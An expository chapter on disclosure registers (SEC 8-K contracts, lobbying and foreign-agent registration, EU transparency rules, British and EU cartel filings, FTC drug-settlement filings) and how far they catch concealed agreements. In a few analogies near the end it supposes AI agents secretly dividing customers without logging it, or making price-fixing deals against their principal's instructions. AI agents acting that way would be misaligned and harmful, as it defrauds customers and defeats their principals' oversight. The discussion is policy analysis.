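On 5 April 2022, a day after Musk disclosed his stake, Twitter announced in a Form 8-K that it had agreed to give him a board seat and that he had agreed not to acquire more than 14.9% of the company while he served. A few days later, Musk decided not to join the board.

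Since 2004, Item 1.01 of Form 8-K has required a company to report a "material definitive agreement" within four business days of signing it. The company must give the date, the parties and a brief description of the important terms. It can generally attach the contract itself to its next quarterly or annual report.

The company decides whether a contract is material. Under a 1976 Supreme Court test, a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder would very probably consider it important. The answer depends on the company's size, so a manufacturer with $100 million in sales may have to report a $50 million supply contract that a customer with $100 billion in sales need not mention.

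Item 1.01 also leaves out contracts made in the ordinary course of business, with exceptions such as contracts on which the company's business substantially depends, like a continuing contract to sell the major part of its output. The agreement must also be enforceable, so the company does not have to report a non-binding letter of intent under this item. Companies can therefore avoid reporting an agreement under Item 1.01 by keeping it non-binding, a gap that Congress narrowed for international agreements when it amended the Case Act in 2022.

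The supplier that promised its March output to both buyer A and buyer B would probably not have to file either contract, because both are ordinary sales and each covers only about a twelfth of a year's output. Even if it had to file them, the filings would be for its shareholders, and buyer A would learn of B's contract only by chance.

The SEC also gave up some control over the filed texts in 2019. Until then, a company that wanted to hide a price or formula in a contract had to send the SEC the full text and apply for confidential treatment. SEC staff could compare the full text with the redacted version and object. Since April 2019, companies have been able to black out terms without applying, as long as the terms are immaterial and, under the rule's current wording, of a type that the company treats as private. The company marks where it has removed text, and the staff can later request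 the full text and an explanation.

The old procedure was a form of confidential filing. The new one saves companies and officials a good deal of work on terms that few investors would miss. It also lets a company judge for itself whether a term is immaterial, and readers can't tell from a marked gap whether the company judged correctly. Unlike a side agreement, though, a marked gap shows readers that something is missing.

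A company that misses the four-day deadline for reporting a contract is penalized less than for most late filings. The SEC can still bring a case, but its rules protect the company from fraud claims based only on the missing 8-K until its next quarterly or annual report is due. The company also keeps its access to a quick procedure for selling new shares, which it could lose by filing other reports late. The SEC made these allowances because managers have only a few days to judge whether a contract is material. The allowances also reduce the risk of waiting when managers are in doubt.

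### Four days of inside knowledge

During those four days a company's directors and officers know about a contract that most investors don't. *The 8-K Trading Gap* (Cohen, Jackson and Mitts, 2015) examined more than 15,000 Form 8-Ks from 2004 to 2014 and found that insiders' trades in this interval earned 0.42% more than expected on average, according to Mondaq's *New Study Released on the 8-K Trading Gap*. At that rate, an insider who bought $100,000 of shares would have made an extra $420, which is a small amount for one trade but a large return for a few days.

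Insiders might have made these trades for unrelated reasons, so the researchers also looked at nearly 4,700 filings about new agreements with customers or suppliers. Such agreements are usually good news. Posner, a lawyer who summarised the paper, writes that insiders were over 20% more likely to buy shares between the signing and the disclosure than in randomly chosen periods of the same length. That pattern is hard to explain unless at least some insiders were trading on the news.

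The delay itself also seems to matter. Most gaps lasted one or four trading days, and insiders traded more in the longest ones, according to Friedman Kaplan's *8-K Gap*. A company could delay its filing to give insiders time to buy, but a complicated contract might also take longer to write up. Cohen and colleagues did not examine whether any of the trading was illegal, and insiders may not have considered a contract important enough to keep them from trading.

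In January 2020 the House of Representatives passed a bill requiring companies to adopt policies against trading in the gap between a reportable event and its filing, but the Senate did not pass it. The SEC could also shorten the filing deadline, since a company that has just signed a contract already has the text. When software agents sign standard terms, the contract could be recorded as it is signed, which would remove the gap.

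### Auditors, officers and opponents

Nobody knows what proportion of the stakes and contracts that should be in these filings is missing. It is probably smaller than in the treaty register, because several kinds of people outside the registry have the means and motive to find omissions.

An independent auditor examines the accounts of every listed company each year. Auditors read the major contracts and may write to customers to confirm the terms and ask about side agreements, because companies have used these to inflate reported sales. In the mid-1990s, sales staff at the database company Informix privately promised resellers refunds or cancellation, contradicting signed contracts that Informix had counted as revenue. When the promises came to light in 1997, Informix had to restate three years of accounts, and its former chief executive later pleaded guilty to fraud. However, auditors look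 mainly for promises that affect the accounts, and an exclusivity clause might not affect them.

Since 2002 the chief executive and chief financial officer have also had to personally certify each quarterly and annual report, and they can go to prison for knowingly certifying a false one. They also certify that the company has procedures for bringing important information to their attention. This is close to the attestation that the State Department refused to request from other agencies. If a company's AI agents make contracts, an executive who has to sign such a statement has a reason to find out what the agents have promised.

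Opponents do the rest of the checking. CSX sued TCI because CSX's directors could lose their seats, and it had the money to pursue the case. The lawsuit gave it access to emails and testimony that no registrar would have seen. Investors who sold too early can also sue for their losses. A state harmed by a secret treaty, however, usually has no way to obtain the other side's papers.

Finally, regulators and readers can check filings against other records. Brokers and banks keep details of every share purchase, and the SEC can demand them. A company's quarterly and annual reports list its important contracts, so a reader can check whether an earlier 8-K announced each one. This would expose a contract that the company reported late, but would miss one that it never judged to be material.

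These checks protect investors much better than they protect anyone else. Most private companies file neither form, however large their contracts. Competitors can also harm customers through agreements that don't need a securities filing, so some governments have required firms to register such agreements.

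## Registers of lobbyists and foreign agents

When a company pays someone to influence a new law, voters usually lack the auditors and lawsuits that help investors uncover some undisclosed deals. Many governments therefore require lobbyists to register. In the United States, lobbying was a $5.3 billion industry in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government.

Most lobbying registers record relationships, spending and contacts, but seldom what anyone promised. Suppose a drug company's lobbyist offers to raise money for a senator's campaign, and the senator agrees to delay a bill on drug prices. One report would show that the company paid a firm to lobby the Senate on health, and another would show the lobbyist's own donations to the senator. Neither would show the bargain, and because it might be a crime, neither side would report it even if the rules required it. Readers would learn only who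 had the opportunity to make such a bargain, which gives a journalist or prosecutor somewhere to start.

### Who counts as a lobbyist

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists register with the Secretary of the Senate and the Clerk of the House of Representatives and report every quarter. A person is a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays for the work, the person makes more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time the person spends on that client over three months. A contact is a spoken or written message to certain officials about policy and similar matters. Time spent preparing for contacts counts towards the 20%.

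A lobbying firm also need not register for a client that pays it $3,500 or less a quarter for lobbying, and an organisation with its own lobbyists is exempt if it spends $16,000 or less a quarter on lobbying. The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House's *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) gives the example of an employee who spends a quarter of her time on a bill and contacts her company's congressman in June. The company does not have to register, because she has made only one contact. When she contacts him again in August, the company has 45 days to register.

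The 20% test measures lobbying as a share of the time spent on one client, though critics often describe it as a share of the lobbyist's whole working time. A former senator who works 100 hours for a bank in a quarter and spends 15 of them on lobbying is not a lobbyist, while a junior colleague who works ten hours for the same bank and spends three of them calling officials is. If the former senator gets close to the limit, he can lower the share by taking on more general advisory work for the bank. He does the calculation himself, and no official routinely checks it.

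The definition also leaves out most senior career civil servants. It covers the president, members of Congress and their staff, the heads of agencies and certain political appointees. A firm can therefore spend months pressing the career manager who is drafting a regulation without making a lobbying contact under the definition.

The quarterly report names the client, the lobbyists, the issues, and the houses of Congress and agencies they lobbied, and gives the income or expenses to the nearest $10,000. Filers must also disclose any senior government posts that a newly listed lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. They don't have to identify the officials they met or the outcome they wanted. A reader might learn that a bank lobbied the Senate about a bill on card fees, but not whether the bank was for or against it.

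### What the yearly audit can find

Congress requires GAO, which also audits the reporting of international agreements, to check compliance with the lobbying law every year. For the 19th of these audits, *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), GAO drew a random sample of 101 quarterly reports covering July 2024 to June 2025, representing 71,497 reports that showed at least $5,000 of lobbying. GAO interviewed the filers and asked them for documents supporting their reports.

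Filers could document their income or expenses for an estimated 94% of reports, all the issue areas for 87%, and all the individual lobbyists for 80%. Most of these estimates have a margin of error of up to ten percentage points. The law does not require lobbyists to keep such documents, so a missing one does not prove a report false. A matching invoice proves little about work that a firm left out of both its invoices and its reports.

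Two of GAO's checks were stronger because they used records that lobbyists had not compiled for the audit. GAO searched firms' websites and LegiStorm, a database of people who have worked in Congress, for lobbyists' earlier jobs, and estimated that 22% of reports may have omitted a government post that should have been disclosed. It also compared 160 of the semiannual reports on political donations with the Federal Election Commission's records, and estimated that 7% of all such reports left out at least one donation. Campaigns must report the larger donations they receive, so one that a lobbyist omits should still appear in the campaign's filing.

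GAO samples reports from the Senate's database, so it cannot find people who never file. The law does not require it to look for them, or to determine whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place. These percentages might therefore stay the same even if many lobbyists stopped registering.

When registered lobbyists miss a report, the Secretary of the Senate or the Clerk of the House writes to them and, after 60 days without a proper answer, refers the case to the US Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia. The office received 12,391 referrals for filing years 2016 to 2025, and in about 46% of them the lobbyist had filed the missing report by December 2025. Many of the unresolved cases concern people who no longer lobby for the firm. GAO's previous audit, *2024 Lobbying Disclosure* (2025), found 3,566 referrals over ten years for missing quarterly reports, which describe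 the lobbying itself. About 63% of those were unresolved.

A violation can bring a civil fine of up to $200,000, and a criminal conviction can bring up to five years in prison. The US Attorney's Office reported no civil or criminal action against a lobbyist in 2025, although it told GAO that it had adequate authority and resources. It had one full-time coordinator and three part-time paralegals for this work and planned to replace an investigator who had retired. It also started sending automatic emails to lobbyists who missed a deadline, which officials believe get quicker answers than letters or phone calls.

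Reminders work because registered firms must file a report every quarter, so the clerks can tell when one is missing. Like the SEC's search for late filers, this method misses anyone who has never filed.

### Estimating unregistered lobbying

The political scientists Timothy LaPira and Herschel Thomas tried to count the lobbyists missing from the register by matching it against a commercial directory. In *How much lobbying is there in Washington?*, LaPira (2013) explains that they drew a random sample from Lobbyists.info, which he compares to a phone book for the industry, and that student assistants looked up each person's past and present jobs. The researchers counted everyone in the private sector who was paid to influence public policy, whether or not they met the legal definition of a lobbyist.

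According to the project's slides, *Shadow Lobbyists*, the directory held 31,967 names in 2012, of which the researchers sampled 367. Of these, 285 were lobbyists in this broad sense, but only 136 had reported any lobbying that year. Another 52 had registered in the past but were inactive, and 97 were unregistered. The researchers therefore estimated that 52.3% of the people lobbying in Washington, or about 13,000 people, did not report it.

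Scaled up to the whole directory, the sample implied 11,850 active registered lobbyists, close to the actual number of 12,389, which is some evidence that the sample was representative. The researchers' estimate of total spending is less reliable because they assumed that each unreported lobbyist accounted for as much money as a registered one, about $270,000 a year. This assumption doubled the estimated size of the industry from $3.3 billion to $6.7 billion. Some unreported people may do very little lobbying, while a former congressional leader may charge far more than the average.

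Many of the people in the 52.3% may have stayed under the 20% limit, so the figure does not measure law-breaking. It could also understate hidden influence, because the directory's publisher took some of its names from the lobbying reports.

*Shadow Lobbyists* (d'Este, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2023) looks for traces of unregistered lobbying in lobbying firms' revenue. It follows former members of Congress and senior congressional staff who joined these firms without registering as lobbyists. A firm's lobbying revenue rose by 10% to 20% when one of them arrived. Hiring unregistered staff with no background in Congress had no comparable effect, so having extra staff does not explain the rise.

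The increase was about as large as the one a typical registered lobbyist brings, so a newcomer who kept to the 20% limit would have had to produce it in about a fifth of the time. A well-known person could do that. Tom Daschle, a former Democratic leader in the Senate, joined the law firm Alston & Bird as a policy adviser, and its lobbying revenue grew from $2.6 million in 2004 to $6.6 million in 2005. He did not register until 2016. Clients may have paid for his advice and reputation while his colleagues contacted officials. The study gives good reason to doubt that people generally keep to the limit, but it cannot identify anyone who broke it.

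Congress may have made the problem worse when it tightened the law in 2007, after the lobbyist Jack Abramoff went to prison for fraud and conspiracy. The amended law added reports on donations and the yearly audits. LaPira told ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that lawyers used to advise clients to register if they were unsure whether they had to, since registering had few drawbacks. After the change, many lawyers suggested that clients reconsider how they calculated their time. The number of registered lobbyists fell from 14,822 in 2007 to 11,143 in 2016, while reported spending rose by almost 9%. The recession and a less active Congress probably explain part of the fall, as LaPira acknowledges. From 2009 the Obama administration also restricted the hiring of recent lobbyists, which gave anyone who wanted a government job another reason not to register.

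Each of these rules raised G, the gain from staying out of the register, without raising the chance of discovery. Chicago's lobbying law has no 20% test, so lobbyists there have one fewer excuse for not registering. In February 2017 the city's ethics board fined David Plouffe, an Uber executive and former adviser to President Obama, $90,000 for lobbying the mayor without registering. The evidence came from the mayor's own emails, which revealed the unregistered lobbying.

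### Foreign agents and their contracts

The Foreign Agents Registration Act of 1938 (FARA) comes closer to a register of commitments. Congress passed it after a committee found that Nazi Germany was spreading propaganda through American firms and citizens. It now applies to people who do political work in the United States at the request or under the direction of a foreign government, party, company or individual. They must register with the Justice Department within ten days of agreeing to act and attach a copy of the contract. If the agreement is oral, they must write out its terms.

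A filed contract can show, for example, that a firm has promised a foreign ministry to arrange meetings with senators for $50,000 a month. An official can also check the contract for fees that depend on political success, which the law forbids. But the contract does not show what the firm or the ministry promised a senator, or any side agreement that they left out of the text.

Agents must also report their activities and payments every six months. They must file letters, leaflets and similar material within 48 hours of sending them to two or more people. The deadline is short because the material may affect a vote. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2017), a watchdog group, told Congress about letters that a lobbying firm, the Livingston Group, distributed for Egypt against a resolution on democracy and human rights there. The firm filed the letters weeks later, after the resolution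 had failed. If the firm had met the deadline, the resolution's supporters might have answered the letters in time, although nobody can know whether that would have changed the result.

The Foreign Agents Registration Act exempts purely commercial activity, religious, academic, scientific and artistic work, and lawyers who represent foreign clients without trying to influence policy. Since 1995, agents for foreign businesses have been able to register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act instead, if the client is not a foreign government or political party. This moves some agents to a lighter register, which does not require them to file their contracts with clients.

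Officials suspected that this exemption and the registration fees introduced in 1993 had reduced the number of registered agents. Active registrations fell from a peak of 916 in 1987 to 360 at the end of 2014, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the National Security Division's Enforcement and Administration* (2016). The inspector general could not confirm how much of the fall these two changes explained.

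The same audit found that 62% of the initial registrations it tested were late, and that half of the agents had filed at least one subsequent report late. Between 1966 and 2015 the Justice Department brought only seven criminal cases under the act. One ended in a conviction at trial, two in guilty pleas under the act, two in guilty pleas to other charges and two in dismissal. The department had not asked a court to order anyone to comply since 1991.

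Some FBI agents told the inspector general that the department was too slow and too reluctant to approve charges. Department officials replied that the law's main purpose was to get people to register, and that they approved charges when they could prove a willful violation. The unit in charge had about eight staff. They read the lobbying reports roughly once a month, looking for signs that a foreign government was directing the work, and sent letters of inquiry to people who might need to register. They could not compel anyone to reply or produce documents, so finding unregistered agents depended largely on what those agents had made public elsewhere.

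### Prosecutions after 2017

Enforcement changed when investigators looked into foreign influence on the 2016 election. Before briefly running Donald Trump's campaign, Paul Manafort had worked for Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, and his party. Two Washington firms lobbied as part of that work, but their nominal client was a centre in Brussels, and they registered under the lighter lobbying law. In June 2017, about three years after the work ended, Manafort's company registered as a foreign agent and reported more than $17 million in fees from the party over two years.

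In September 2018 Manafort pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that included breaking FARA, and Trump pardoned him in December 2020. Skadden, a large law firm that had also worked for Ukraine, agreed in January 2019 to give up $4.6 million in fees and to register late. The Justice Department brought more cases in the few years after 2017 than in the previous fifty, though it lost some. New registrations rose, which fits the view that p, the chance of discovery and punishment, matters a good deal. But news coverage also made the law better known, so some people may have registered because they had just learned of it.

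The department was less successful with civil suits. In 2022 it sued the casino owner Steve Wynn to make him register, alleging that he had lobbied Trump on China's behalf in 2017. Wynn denied having been China's agent. In June 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that the government could not force a person to register once the relationship with the foreign client had ended. An agent who goes undetected until then can therefore stay off the register permanently.

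In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told prosecutors to limit criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". She directed the unit that runs the register to concentrate on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance. Agents still had to register and file their contracts, but an ordinary lobbyist who failed to do so now had little reason to fear prosecution. The Wynn ruling also prevented the government from suing to make agents register after their work had ended.

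An agent who relies on the 2025 policy still takes some risk. The policy is one attorney general's instruction, which a later one can withdraw, and prosecutors generally have five years to bring a charge. An agent who kept a contract secret in 2026 could therefore still be charged under a later attorney general. The threat of prosecution is weaker than it was in 2019, but the agent cannot easily tell by how much.

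### The European Union's condition on meetings

The European Union encourages lobbyists to register by limiting the access of those who don't. Since late 2014, members of the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, have agreed to meet only lobbyists listed in the Transparency Register. The same rule has applied to their personal advisers and to the directors-general who head the Commission's departments. Lobbyists must also register to get an entry badge for the European Parliament or speak at its committee hearings. An agreement that took effect in July 2021 extended the system to the Council, where national governments negotiate, and let each institution set its own conditions.

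Registrants declare whom they represent, which EU laws they seek to influence, and roughly how much they spend on or earn from lobbying. The register grew from about 7,000 organisations at the end of 2014 to more than 11,000 three years later. An increase of this size soon after the Commission stopped meeting unregistered lobbyists is what one would expect if that condition worked, although there were other influences and the number of filings does not measure completeness. In the United States, registration fell over roughly the same years under a law with much heavier penalties.

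In April 2024 the European Court of Auditors reported that the EU's lobbying register gave useful but limited information. Lobbyists did not have to register to meet officials below director-general, even though those officials write most of the first drafts. Unplanned meetings, telephone calls and emails did not require registration either. Lobbyists classified themselves, and some could avoid disclosing their funders by picking a certain category. The register's staff could question or remove an entry, but they could not fine anyone or demand internal papers.

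The Commission dealt with part of this in December 2024. From January 2025, all its managers, down to heads of unit, may hold planned meetings on policy only with registered lobbyists and must publish those meetings. An unregistered lobbyist can still telephone an official who works for a head of unit, but the change made it harder to stay off the register for anyone who needs regular meetings with the people in charge of a draft.

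A case in the European Parliament showed how much a lobbying register depends on the people who control access. In December 2022 Belgian police arrested Pier Antonio Panzeri, a former member, in an investigation into whether Qatar and Morocco had paid for influence there. Both countries denied it. Panzeri later admitted his part under a deal with prosecutors. His campaign group, Fight Impunity, had taken part in events at the Parliament although it was not in the register. Panzeri also still had many friends among the members. Since 2023 all members have had to publish their meetings with lobbyists.

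Registration did not prevent suspected misconduct either. In March 2025 Belgian police searched offices in an investigation into suspected bribery of members of the European Parliament by lobbyists for Huawei, a Chinese technology company that was in the register. The company said it had a zero-tolerance policy towards corruption. Within days the Parliament suspended Huawei's lobbyists' badges, and the Commission stopped meeting them. The institutions could act without waiting for a court, but the company's entry in the register had not alerted anyone to the alleged payments.

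### Access compared with penalties

Concealment is worthwhile when G > pF + L, the condition given earlier, so losing access can matter more than a large penalty. Suppose a trade association would gain 20,000 a year from keeping its lobbying quiet. If the penalty is 200,000 and the chance of receiving it is one in a thousand, the expected penalty is only 200, so the association doesn't register. If officials refuse to meet it until it registers, and the meetings are worth 50,000 a year, it registers. Officials can enforce this without an investigator by checking the register before they agree to a meeting.

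Access is therefore the better tool for getting an organisation to register, if it wants something a gatekeeper controls, but it does much less to make the entry true. An official who checks that a lobbyist is listed is unlikely to check whether the lobbyist has understated its spending by half. Penalties and audits are still necessary for false entries, and GAO's comparison of donations with campaign records is a better model for checking entries than anything in the EU system.

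Making access conditional on registration is also less effective if lobbyists can get around the condition. If the association can get most of what it wants by telephoning junior officials, the 50,000 in the example may shrink to 5,000, and secrecy becomes worthwhile again. A company that refused to deal with unlogged AI agents would have the same problem if its sales staff kept accepting orders by email. Gatekeepers may also want the meeting as much as the lobbyist does. A member of parliament who needs campaign money or expert help on a bill has a reason not to check the register first.

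The United States would find it harder to copy the EU's approach in full because the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. A law barring unregistered people from speaking to Congress would probably be challenged in court. Individual members could still adopt the rule for their own offices and publish their diaries, as European commissioners do. A researcher could then compare the diaries with the lobbying reports to find meetings that no lobbyist reported, which GAO cannot do with its yearly sample.

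## Filing agreements between competitors

Competition law, unlike most lobbying law, has produced registers that contain the agreements themselves. Customers pay more when the makers of a product agree on a price, and some governments have required firms to file such agreements for officials to judge. Britain kept a public register from 1956, the European Community took filings from 1962, and the United States has taken confidential filings since 2003 for one kind of deal between drug companies.

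### The British register

In the early 1950s many British manufacturers fixed prices openly, through trade associations with written rules. The Restrictive Trade Practices Act of August 1956 required firms to register these agreements rather than banning them outright. The Registrar, the official who received them, took them to a new Restrictive Practices Court. According to Hansard's *Restrictive Trade Practices Registration* (1956), the first agreements firms had to register included those on common prices and on level tendering, in which competitors submit the same bid. Agreements that affected only exports went to the trade ministry and stayed off the register.

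The Court presumed that every registered restriction was against the public interest. To keep one, the firms had to prove that it brought at least one of seven benefits listed in the Act, such as protecting the public from injury, and that the benefit outweighed the harm. This was hard. In 1963 tyre makers defended a scheme they ran with five trade associations, arguing that it kept the public safer. According to Commercial Motor's *Tyre Trade Register To End* (1963), the judge accepted that they had administered it in good faith but was not satisfied that people would face greater risks without it.

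Firms filed readily at first. The Registrar had received about 1,200 agreements by the end of February 1957, according to Hansard (1957), and from 15 April anyone could inspect the register for a shilling. By the end of 1959 the total was 2,240. Broadberry (2003), reviewing George Symeonidis's book *The Effects of Competition*, explains that firms registered their agreements because they clearly expected the Court to take a relaxed view of them.

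In January 1959 the Restrictive Practices Court struck down the cotton spinners' minimum prices, although it accepted that this would put people out of work in Lancashire. By April firms had ended 205 registered agreements or removed the restrictions from them, and they were doing the same with another 150 (Hansard, 1959). By the following January they had abandoned 770. The Court had examined only nine, approving one in full and another in part, and had made orders against 34 more with the parties' consent. Marcus Lipton, a member of parliament, complained that at this rate the job would take about a hundred years (Hansard, 1960). But the Court did not need to hear every case, because lawyers could tell from a few strict judgments what would happen to the rest.

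Hansard (1968) gives the last full count in these debates. By the end of 1967 firms had registered 2,605 agreements, of which 1,865 fixed prices. The Court had declared 230 agreements contrary to the public interest, and in 195 cases the parties had given up their defence. New filings had fallen from 2,240 in the first three years to 365 in the next eight. Firms may have been making fewer agreements or learned not to file them.

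### Exchanging prices instead of fixing them

The 1956 Act covered agreements in which firms accepted restrictions on their conduct. A promise to tell competitors about prices did not obviously restrict anything, so firms could drop a price agreement and exchange price lists instead. Suppose three manufacturers have agreed to charge £100. They cancel the agreement, and each promises to send the others its new price list on the day it changes. A firm that cuts its price to £95 can expect the others to match it before it has won many customers, so it has little reason to cut.

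Ministers could not say how common this was. In the 1959 debate Sir Lynn Ungoed-Thomas asked how many of the abandoned agreements firms had replaced with others outside the Act, and the minister replied that he had no information that any had been. By 1968 the government acknowledged that such information agreements existed but said it could not usefully estimate their number. The Court dealt with some of them, holding in the mid-1960s that tyre makers who told each other their intended bids had in effect agreed on them, contrary to promises they had already given the Court. Parliament then brought price exchanges within the registration system, and the *Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1976*, which consolidated the earlier laws, applied to "information provisions" as well as restrictions.

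### Secret cartels and the 1968 change

The 1956 Act did little to penalise a firm that failed to register an agreement. The *Restrictive Trade Practices Act 1968* made unregistered restrictions void and made it unlawful to carry them out, and anyone who lost money because of one could sue for damages. The Act also let the government exempt some agreements of importance to the national economy from registration.

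Making the restriction void had the same weakness as the League of Nations' rule on treaties, since members of a secret cartel don't ask a court to enforce their agreement. The right to damages was a better idea because it let someone with a motive to sue do so. If four concrete suppliers secretly shared out the jobs in a town and a builder overpaid by £10,000, the builder could claim that amount. But a builder who received four plausible quotes had no way of knowing that the suppliers had discussed them. Makers of telephone cable did compensate the Post Office in the 1970s over an unregistered agreement, though the courts seem never to have awarded damages under this provision in a reported case.

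Officials had no power to fine a cartel the first time they found it. They could ask the Court to order the firms not to do it again, and only a firm that broke the order faced a fine, for contempt of court. Makers of ready-mixed concrete broke such orders repeatedly. In one case, local managers of several companies in Oxfordshire fixed prices and shared out work although their employers had forbidden it. The companies argued that they could not be parties to an agreement they had banned. In 1994 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, rejected this argument because a company acts through its employees and these managers had made the deal in the course of their work. Courts might also treat a principal as a party to a price-fixing agreement that its AI agent made against instructions, although the judges in this case were considering human employees.

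Most agreements never reached a judge. Merkin, in *Registration Defences and the Restrictive Trade Practices Act*, wrote that under the 1976 law parties ended almost all clearly objectionable agreements and officials dealt with the rest by negotiation. Because the duty to register depended on how a clause was drafted rather than its effect on the market, lawyers filed many harmless contracts and could redraft harmful ones to avoid filing. In March 2000, the Competition Act 1998 replaced the registration system with a general prohibition on anticompetitive agreements and fines of up to 10% of a firm's turnover.

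### What happened to the industries

The British register allowed an unusually good test of the effects of ending cartels. Most cartel research relies on cartels that the authorities caught, which may differ from the rest. Symeonidis instead used the 1956 Act to compare British manufacturing industries that had to cancel price agreements with those that had none to cancel, over about 20 years. If profits fell in the first group while holding steady in the second, the end of the agreements would be the likely cause.

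Price competition did intensify in the affected industries during the 1960s, but Symeonidis found no significant long-run effect on profits. Instead, the number of firms fell sharply. His explanation, which draws on the economist John Sutton, is that firms enter an industry as long as they can cover their fixed costs. Suppose each factory costs 50 a year to run, and the industry earns 1,000 a year above its other costs while the cartel lasts. The industry then has room for 20 factories, each just covering its costs. If competition lowers prices and cuts those earnings to 600, eight factories close or merge, and the remaining 12 make the same average profit as before.

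Symeonidis cites several other economists who found that cartels raise both prices and profits considerably. Their findings are compatible with his, because a cartel can be very profitable until new firms enter and share the gains, and some markets are hard to enter. His comparison also depends on the register. If some industries in the second group had secret agreements that nobody filed, or if some in the first switched to exchanging price lists, the two groups were more alike than they look, and ending collusion had a larger effect than his comparison shows.

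### Why so many firms notified Brussels

The European Economic Community, the forerunner of the European Union, also built its early competition policy on filing. Article 85 of its founding treaty prohibited agreements that restricted competition and made them automatically void, but it allowed exceptions for agreements whose benefits, such as better products, justified the restriction. Under Regulation 17 of 1962, only the European Commission could grant an exception, and only to firms that had notified it of the agreement. Notification was voluntary, but the Commission could not backdate an exception to before the notification.

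This made L, the loss of effect in the earlier condition for when concealment is worthwhile, large for ordinary businesses. Suppose a French manufacturer gives a German dealer the sole right to sell its machines in Germany, and the dealer spends heavily on a showroom. If the manufacturer later appoints a second dealer, the first needs a court to enforce the contract. A German court could treat the contract as void if nobody had notified the European Commission. Notification usually also protected firms from fines, so lawyers had strong reasons to recommend it.

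By 1967 the European Commission had a backlog of 37,450 cases. Its *White Paper on Modernisation of the Rules Implementing Articles 85 and 86* (1999) describes how it tried to reduce the load. The Commission told firms that agreements of minor importance did not fall under the prohibition, and it issued block exemptions, which approved whole categories of agreements, such as exclusive distribution, without anyone having to file them. Officials still had to translate formal decisions into every official language and consult the member states, so from the early 1970s they mostly sent comfort letters, which said that the Commission saw no reason to act. By the late 1990s they were sending 150 to 200 a year, and at that rate the 1967 backlog would have taken about two centuries to clear.

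The European Commission closed more than 90% of notifications with comfort letters or by putting the file away. Firms got a quick answer, but usually without any public notice that would have let competitors or customers object. The European Court of Justice held in 1980 that the letters did not bind national courts. Firms also learned that they could delay or stop a case before a national court or authority by notifying the agreement in Brussels.

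The White Paper acknowledged that the large number of notifications had distracted the Commission from the worst agreements, which firms almost never notified. In more than 35 years, the Commission had prohibited only nine notified agreements that no one had complained about. Between 1988 and 1998, it began only 13% of its new cases on its own initiative. An advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups had warned in March 1961 that a filing system would overload the Commission with paperwork and leave it no time to examine what agreements did in practice.

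Filing had some value at first. In 1962 few officials knew how European industries worked, few victims complained, and nobody was sure what the exceptions meant. Officials learned about the markets from the notifications and used the cases to build a body of rules. By 1999 firms and their lawyers could apply those rules themselves, so the Commission learned less from each new notification.

The Commission considered less burdensome versions of the notification system but chose to abolish it. Sharing notifications with national authorities would only have moved the work, and treating agreements as approved unless the Commission objected within six months would have encouraged firms to notify even more. Under Regulation 1/2003, which applied from May 2004, an agreement that meets the conditions for an exception is valid from the start. Firms judge for themselves whether their agreements meet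 those conditions, and the Commission, national authorities and courts can check afterwards.

The firms that notified their agreements to the Commission were mostly harmless and needed legal enforcement. Cartels did not need it, and filing would only have alerted the Commission to them. Voiding unlogged commitments between AI agents could have the same result. Firms would log every routine order, while two agents dividing customers between them would log nothing.

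### Paying a rival to stay off the market

The American filing rule is much narrower. A maker of generics (cheaper copies of medicines) can ask a court to find another company's patent on a medicine invalid. If the generic maker wins, prices fall steeply, so both companies can earn more by settling.

Suppose the patent holder earns 1,000 a year while it is the drug's only seller. With a generic on sale, it would earn 300 and the generic company 200. The patent holder can pay the generic company 300 to drop the lawsuit and stay off the market. It then keeps 700 instead of 300, and the generic company gets 300 instead of 200. Patients and insurers lose the 500 they would have saved. This is called a reverse payment, or pay for delay. In 1994, Bristol-Myers Squibb agreed to pay Schein Pharmaceuticals $72.5 million to abandon a challenge to one of its patents and stay out of the market until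 the patent expired almost six years later.

Since 2003, the Medicare Modernization Act has required brand-name and generic drug makers that settle a patent dispute to each file the settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, and to describe any oral terms in writing. The original penalty for failing to comply was up to $11,000 a day. The agencies keep the agreements confidential, and the public sees only the FTC staff's yearly counts.

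Filing an agreement does not mean that the FTC approves it. The agency's *MMA Reports No Tricks or Treats Just Facts* (2020) explains that it may have concerns about a filed agreement even if it takes no action. Companies therefore have no reason to file agreements that the law doesn't cover. Because of this, and because FTC staff review only one kind of deal, they have received at most 245 final settlements in a year and have largely avoided the overload that the European Commission experienced.

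### Did filing or the Supreme Court stop the payments?

In June 2013, the Supreme Court ruled in FTC v. Actavis that a settlement in which the patent holder pays its challenger can break competition law. The FTC's counts, from its *Overview of Agreements Filed in FY 2021*, cover years before and after the ruling. Each fiscal year begins in the previous October. The last column leaves out deals whose only payment was less than $7 million towards the generic company's legal fees, because such a payment is unlikely to be a reward for delay.

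| Fiscal year | Settlements filed | With delay and compensation | Same, excluding small legal fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 2006 | 28 | 14 | 13 |
| 2008 | 66 | 16 | 15 |
| 2010 | 113 | 31 | 17 |
| 2012 | 140 | 40 | 33 |
| 2013 | 145 | 29 | 15 |
| 2014 | 160 | 21 | 11 |
| 2016 | 232 | 30 | 1 |
| 2018 | 245 | 38 | 2 |
| 2021 | 199 | 33 | 0 |

Filing alone did not stop the payments. Companies reported them to the FTC for nine years, while the number of settlements that included them rose from 0 to 33 (last column). The share of settlements with payments fell from 46% in 2006 to 24% in 2012 because the total number of settlements grew faster.

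The counts follow changes in the law more closely. In 2004 companies had reason to fear the FTC, which had been bringing cases against such deals. In 2005 a federal appeals court threw out one of the most important of these cases, and other courts then took a similar view, allowing most payments as long as the delay did not outlast the patent. Payments returned at once. In July 2012 a different appeals court ruled against a payment in the K-Dur case. Troutman Pepper's *FTC Report Tallies Hatch-Waxman Settlements for FY2013* calls fiscal year 2013 the first full one in which companies expected that competition law might apply to deals they had thought safe. The count in the last column fell from 33 to 15 that year, although the Supreme Court did not rule until the year's last few months.

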